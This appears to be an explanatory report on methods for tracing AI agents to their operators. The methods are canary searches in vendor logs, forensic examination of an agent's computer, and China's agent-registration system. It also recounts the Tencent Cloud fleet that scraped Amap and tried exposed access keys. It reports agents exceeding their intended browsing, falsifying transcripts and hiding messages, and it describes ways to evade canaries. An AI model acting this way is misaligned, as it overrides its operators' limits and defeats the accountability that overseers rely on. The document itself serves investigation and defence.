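Outsiders had good circumstantial evidence about who ran the agents on DseWiki, but OpenAI's confirmation settled the question. Chocron and colleagues designed their canary protocol for cases in which nobody confirms who ran an agent. Investigators can also examine the computer an agent ran on or, if the agent was registered in advance, check its signature.

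### How the canary protocol works

The protocol involves five parties. An operator runs an agent, and the agent calls a model that a vendor hosts. A victim reports harm to an authority, which could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation that the vendor recognises. The search then has four steps:

1. The authority plants canaries, or pieces of distinctive content, in something the agent is about to read, such as a reply to a scam message or a page on a website.
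2. It notes when the agent read them and sends the canaries to each participating vendor, with a narrow time window around that moment.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks the ones that match.
4. The vendor warns or suspends the account behind a match, or passes the result to the authority.

If the agent accepts messages, the authority can write to it, and the message's timestamp sets the time window for the search. If the agent picks its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there, which are files or pages that set off an alarm when opened. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

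The vendor has to cooperate, but the operator doesn't. The vendor must have logged the input of each call with a time, a session and an account, and kept the log. It must also answer honestly and keep the request secret from the operator. Chocron and colleagues exclude both dishonest vendors and agents whose models run on the operator's own hardware.

### Exact codes and combinations of properties

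The simplest canary is an exact string, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. Their example is the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer-support message. Each of the six characters after the hyphen can be any of 36 letters and digits, which gives 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes. Suppose the vendor's window contains a million calls, each with one unrelated random code. The chance that any of them matches the canary by accident is about 1 million in 2.2 billion, or 0.05 percent.

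A genuine match can still point to the wrong account. If the code is on a public page, the search finds every agent that read the page in that window, including one that opened it for an innocent user. A website can avoid this by showing each visitor a different code.

Exact codes also get lost when software changes the text before it reaches the model. An operator may do this to avoid tracing, but it also happens innocently, as when a voice agent mistranscribes a code or a browsing agent summarises a page. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content's meaning, style or structure that normally survive a paraphrase. For example, a caller might sound anxious and keep returning to the same topic.

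Many sessions share any one property, so the authority plants several. It starts from a list of n candidate properties, secretly draws a set K of k properties from the list, and works them all into what the agent reads. A classifier then scores each session in the vendor's window. If F is the set of properties it detects, the session matches when

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

A session matches if it has at least m of the k planted properties. Suppose each property occurs in 10 percent of innocent sessions, independently of the others. A search for one property would match 10 percent of those sessions, while a search for at least three of five would match only about 0.9 percent. Real properties tend to occur together (for example, an anxious caller may also be more likely to repeat a question), so the false-match rate has to be measured.

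The protocol doesn't depend on keeping the list secret. In the conversation tests the list had 30 properties, and an operator who knew all of them would have to suppress 28 to be certain of escaping a three-out-of-five rule.

### How often the search finds the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. Communication agents took part in conversations that a language model had written. Web agents read pages from a public web archive. Cyber agents tried to break into 15 practice websites the researchers had built.

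The search recovered every code from the conversations and the practice websites when nothing altered the incoming text. Recovering codes from web pages was harder because agents often process a page before the model sees it. Even when another language model first extracted the page's content, the visible codes the researchers report on reached the agent's model more than 60 percent of the time.

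The next table gives results for semantic canaries with five planted properties. An operator who "rewords" paraphrases all incoming text. An operator who "replaces" knows the list and uses software to swap each property it detects for a different one.

| Agent and matching rule | Found, no evasion | Found, operator rewords | Found, operator replaces | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
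| Communication, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches become a bigger problem when many sessions are active. If 10,000 sessions are active in the window and one belongs to the agent, a search with the communication rule would return about 150 unrelated sessions, and one with the web rule about 1,060. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review, which seems right. Stricter rules shorten the list. With six out of nine properties, the false-match rate in conversations fell to 0.2 percent, or about 20 unrelated sessions in 10,000, but the search missed 21 percent of the marked conversations.

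An authority in contact with the agent could also repeat the test with a new secret draw each time. If errors were independent, an innocent account would match the communication rule three times in a row with a probability of 0.015³, or about 3 in a million, while the account that runs the agent would do so about 90 percent of the time. The errors won't be fully independent, because some people's conversations naturally contain more of the listed properties, but an account that matches three times is still a much better suspect than one that matches once.

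Replacing properties was most effective in conversations, where each property appears in only one message. A web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, so some of the signal usually remains. Planting more properties helped the search somewhat. When a match required four of nine planted properties, the search found 99.4 percent of marked conversations if the operator did nothing and 47 percent if the operator replaced properties.

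Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion also hurts the operator, because software that removes the properties damages information the agent needs. The evidence for this is mixed. In conversations with nine planted properties, replacement roughly doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. With six properties, cyber agents succeeded in 17 percent of attempts with replacement and 39 percent without it. But with five properties, the number used in the table, they did slightly better with replacement than without. Each of those rates comes from only 28 attempts, so chance could explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much, if at all, evasion hurts performance with five properties.

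The detection rates may also be too high for web and cyber agents. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the properties. The researchers did not compare examples of equal length.

#### The cost of searching

The compute needed for a search depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed exact-string searches on 2,000 to 13,000 web pages and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of pages. Searching tokenised text, the form that models process, was about twice as fast as searching characters. A large vendor may have millions of sessions in a window, far more than this test covered, but exact searches take little compute and are easy to divide among many machines.

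Semantic searches take more compute because a classifier has to score every session. Vendors already run similar classifiers to detect unsafe use, and the paper proposes building on those. The vendor would also have to store the text or the model's activations until a request arrives.

### What a vendor's log can't provide

The protocol can't trace self-hosted models, but it covers open-weight models on commercial hosting services, because those services also log calls against an account. But the account may belong to a reseller or to someone whose access key was stolen, so finding it may not end the investigation.

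Sometimes the vendor and the operator are the same company, as OpenAI was for the wiki agents and Anthropic was for the agent that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In such cases, an outside authority would be sending its confidential request to the company under investigation. An honest company could use the canary to find the right run quickly, but the protocol does not protect against a dishonest one.

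Short log retention also limits the search. An authority can't plant a canary after the fact, but it may not need to, because any long passage that the agent read can serve as an exact-string canary if no other session in the window contains it. The Philadelphia police could have used the text of the page about the killing and the time the tip arrived, but they would first have had to suspect that an AI wrote the tip.

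### Questioning a fleet of agents on Tencent Cloud

In October 2026, a group of researchers called Swarmchasers used hidden text to contact agents directly, without any vendor's help. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) report in *We found a Chinese fleet* that the agents made more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. They were looking for details such as which entrance of a zoo most visitors navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried other routes, including access keys that companies had left exposed in public code, but most attempts failed.

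The researchers found the agents during a hackathon on tracking AI swarms. They noticed that Amap had become the most-scanned site on urlquery.net, a URL scanner where researchers had earlier found traces of OpenAI's agents. They call the agents they found a fleet because they saw no evidence of coordination.

#### Evidence from the network

The agents collected some of their results in temporary online inboxes. All 17 inboxes that the researchers could still view on 5 October had been set up from Tencent Cloud servers, according to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026). Requests sent directly by the agents' code also carried the label of a proxy called "hysandbox-ats". In August, Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses ending in "hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com", and "HY" is the prefix of its Hunyuan AI brand.

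Like the Azure addresses on DseWiki, this is better evidence of where the agents ran than of who ran them. The sandbox's name suggests that it was one of Tencent's own systems, but Tencent could have let an outside customer use it. FintecDaily warned readers that the evidence did not establish that Tencent ran the agents.

#### A mailbox for agents

The team published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still active. Soon afterwards, it found a message in one of the agents' inboxes that seemed to refer to the report. According to 钛媒体's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), the message was a code comment that used the team's own word, "fleet". The team couldn't be sure who had written it.

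The researchers then added text to the report that human readers could not see but an agent fetching the page would read. The text advertised a data lookup service for agents, which the researchers ran themselves with the help of a Claude agent. The service received about ten requests for map data.

On 7 October, one agent told Eicher and colleagues that its operator was checking a public fact about a tourist site. After receiving the data it wanted, it thanked them and wrote that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox. It declined, for security reasons, to describe the sandbox's processes or network. Other agents disagreed about whether they were taking a benchmark test. Some identified themselves as Claude, which the researchers think was probably a mistake. One replied that it was a single session and not the fleet under investigation.

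Messages to the mailbox showed that the senders had found the hidden text, and their questions about Amap linked them to the fleet. The mailbox was much less useful for identifying the operator, because the agents had found it through a report on their own activity and could have picked up Tencent's name from that report. The researchers also had to give the agents data to keep them talking. This did little harm when an agent asked about a zoo gate, but the researchers could hardly have done the same for one looking for someone's home address.

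#### What Tencent confirmed

Tencent responded on 16 October, two days after the full report appeared. It acknowledged that agents used to evaluate third-party models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). Tencent's Hunyuan unit denied that the activity came from Hunyuan models and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The company promised stricter network controls and closer monitoring. Alibaba declined to comment.

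Press accounts differed on how much Tencent's statement settled. Amir (2026), in *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, treated it as an admission that Tencent was testing the agents. Two days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud reach*, still described the incident as raising questions about who controlled them. Amir's reading seems better, because Tencent described its own intentions for the agents and promised to change their controls.

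The Reuters story doesn't identify the models, their vendors or the Tencent team in charge. According to FintecDaily, the researchers thought the agents' code looked more like code from Hunyuan or GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, than from Claude. That conflicts in part with Tencent's denial, but code style is weak evidence of which model wrote the code. The public has good reason to think Tencent ran the agents but can't tell whose model they used.

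Any company whose hosted model might have been involved could have helped by searching its logs for the mailbox's address, which was effectively a lexical canary. The search would also have found sessions in which people had asked an assistant to summarise the report, but few of those would have contained a question about zoo entrances.

### Examining the agent's own computer

Investigators who have the computer an agent ran on can learn a lot without a vendor's help. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun ran on. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, copied the disk after each one, and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

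OpenClaw keeps almost everything in one hidden folder. The most valuable files are the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model's vendor returned. Other files hold the agent's memory, its scheduled tasks and earlier versions of its settings. If the user gives instructions through Telegram, the transcript includes the sender's name and account number. The folder also contains the access keys for the vendor's model, which can lead investigators to the vendor account.

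An investigator can use these files to trace an action to a user's message, a scheduled task or the agent's own reasoning. Scott Shambaugh had no such evidence about the article that attacked him, and had to rely on what an anonymous operator chose to publish.

Agents may be able to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs, and an OpenClaw agent may be able to run commands on the machine that stores its transcripts. Investigators can check for tampering by comparing a transcript with the software's separate running log. A tool call that appears only in the log suggests that the transcript was altered. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, typically when it next starts, so this check may be possible for only about a day. Transcripts last longer, and when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript file instead of erasing it.

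OpenClaw also does not save the exact text the model was given when it made a decision, and it often receives only a summary of the model's reasoning from the vendor. Investigators can't recover the missing information by running the agent again, because the same request can produce different actions. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a list of periodic checks.

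The study covers one version of OpenClaw on Linux. It examined only the disk, not the computer's memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the evidence lasts in normal use.

The main difficulty is getting hold of the right computer. Investigators usually have to identify the operator first, perhaps through a canary search, and the operator may wipe the disk before they arrive. If the model also ran on that computer, the disk may hold the only full record of what the agent did.

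### Signing actions under a registered identity

People use canaries and disk examinations after they suspect an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a national system that China has built to register agents beforehand. The system divides identifying information between two government bodies, which keeps an operator's name from businesses but lets the state recover it.

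A person proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service passes a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The Center links that number to the public key of the person's AI agent, a code that others can use to check the agent's signatures. Neither body can link a name to an agent by itself, because the ministry can match the number only to a name and the Center can match it only to the person's agents.

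When the agent calls a service that requires registration, it presents a signed credential, which the service records. To trace the agent, a legal authority has to compel the Center to disclose the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. This works even if the agent runs on a private computer with an open-weight model, because tracing depends on the agent's signature rather than a vendor's log.

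The paper acknowledges that the system doesn't cover harm an agent causes outside signed or credentialed interactions, so investigators still need conventional evidence in those cases. Registration is voluntary under current law, and services can accept agents that have no credential. An action can easily fall outside such a scheme. For example, many requests from the fleet on Tencent Cloud reached Amap through a public URL scanner, so Amap would have seen the scanner and not the agent.

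Signatures don't always identify the agent that acted. Sub-agents can share their parent's key, so a trace may lead only to the group. And because a person proves their identity only once, someone acting as a front can register any number of agents for the real operator.

This paper predates the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no measurements, so readers can't yet use it to judge how well the system works. Several of its authors work for the institutions that operate the system, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

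### How the methods deal with the four gaps

All three methods can connect an agent to someone, but each helps only with some of the ways in which agents' actions go unrecorded.

| Gap | Canary search | Agent's computer | Registered identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Finds the account if the other party plants a canary in the chat | Shows the chat and the operator's instructions | Identifies the agent if the chat service requires a credential |
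| Silent reading | Finds the account if the page contained a canary | Shows which pages the agent opened and what it did with them | Identifies visitors only where the site requires a credential |
| Acts by people | Finds nothing unless the person brings a reply back to the AI | Shows the AI's draft or advice | Record leads to the person |
| Hidden messages | Finds the accounts that read the visible text | May show an instruction to hide something | Shows who sent the visible text |

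The canary protocol is best suited to persuasion, because the agent has to read what the other person writes. A victim of a romance scam could let the police put a canary in the next reply. None of the methods shows whether the agent's words changed the victim's mind. Customers of Salvi and colleagues' bookshop knew which shop they were dealing with, so they would have gained little from a canary.

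Investigators can trace an agent that silently reads a page only if someone prepared the page before the agent arrived. A forum could do this for its users, but the author of an old post usually can't. If the agent works from a copied archive, investigators could still search for a passage from it, but they wouldn't know when to look because the agent never visited the original page. The search is impossible when a model recognises someone from its training data, because the agent never has to open the page.

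When a person acts on an AI's advice, the affected party deals only with the person. A canary in the affected party's reply could still reach the model if the person pastes that reply into the chat and asks what to write next. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who let Claude script their messages may have done this. A vendor could then use the affected party's words to find the chat, but only if the affected party suspected that an AI was involved.

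Investigators can find out who exchanged a text without learning that it contained a hidden message. The agent's computer is the most promising source of evidence, because the operator's instructions or the agent's reasoning may mention the code used to hide the message. If the model learned to hide messages in training, there may be no instruction to find.

### Abuse of tracing and the cost to privacy

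A canary search reveals who read something, so a government could use one against people who have done nothing wrong. It could plant a code on a dissident website and ask vendors which accounts' agents opened the page. A company might do something similar to find out which of its customers use a rival's shopping agent.

As safeguards, Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests each party can make, and keep records for audit. Vendors would run the search themselves, so the authority would not see unrelated sessions, and staff would review a match before acting on it. These rules would stop casual misuse but would do less against a government that can order a vendor to comply, because the same government may also decide what counts as a legitimate reason.

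False matches matter more when the search is secret. Vendors don't tell the operator about the request because a guilty operator could react, but this means an innocent one can't explain before the vendor suspends the account. A vendor should therefore require much stronger evidence to close an account or disclose a name than to send a warning.

Longer log retention helps investigators but also exposes every other customer's conversations to leaks, court orders and curious employees. A vendor could reduce this risk by keeping the full text briefly and preserving a session for longer only after it receives a valid request. That would protect most users, but if a victim reported the harm a month later, the text would probably be gone.

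China's system hides people's names from businesses but offers little protection from the state, which can compel both government bodies. Only a legal authority can obtain a name, so victims can't trace an agent themselves, and the person traced is not notified. The Center can also link all of a person's agents without knowing the person's name. Each body can keep a log of its own part, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check whether officials are misusing their powers. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* recommends independent oversight, time limits on tracing powers and published statistics.

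Examining a computer reveals the most about its owner. An OpenClaw folder can contain years of private messages, voice notes, a profile of the user, and keys to other accounts, nearly all of it irrelevant to the incident. Searching for one exact code is the least intrusive method, because the vendor has to examine only the sessions that contain it.
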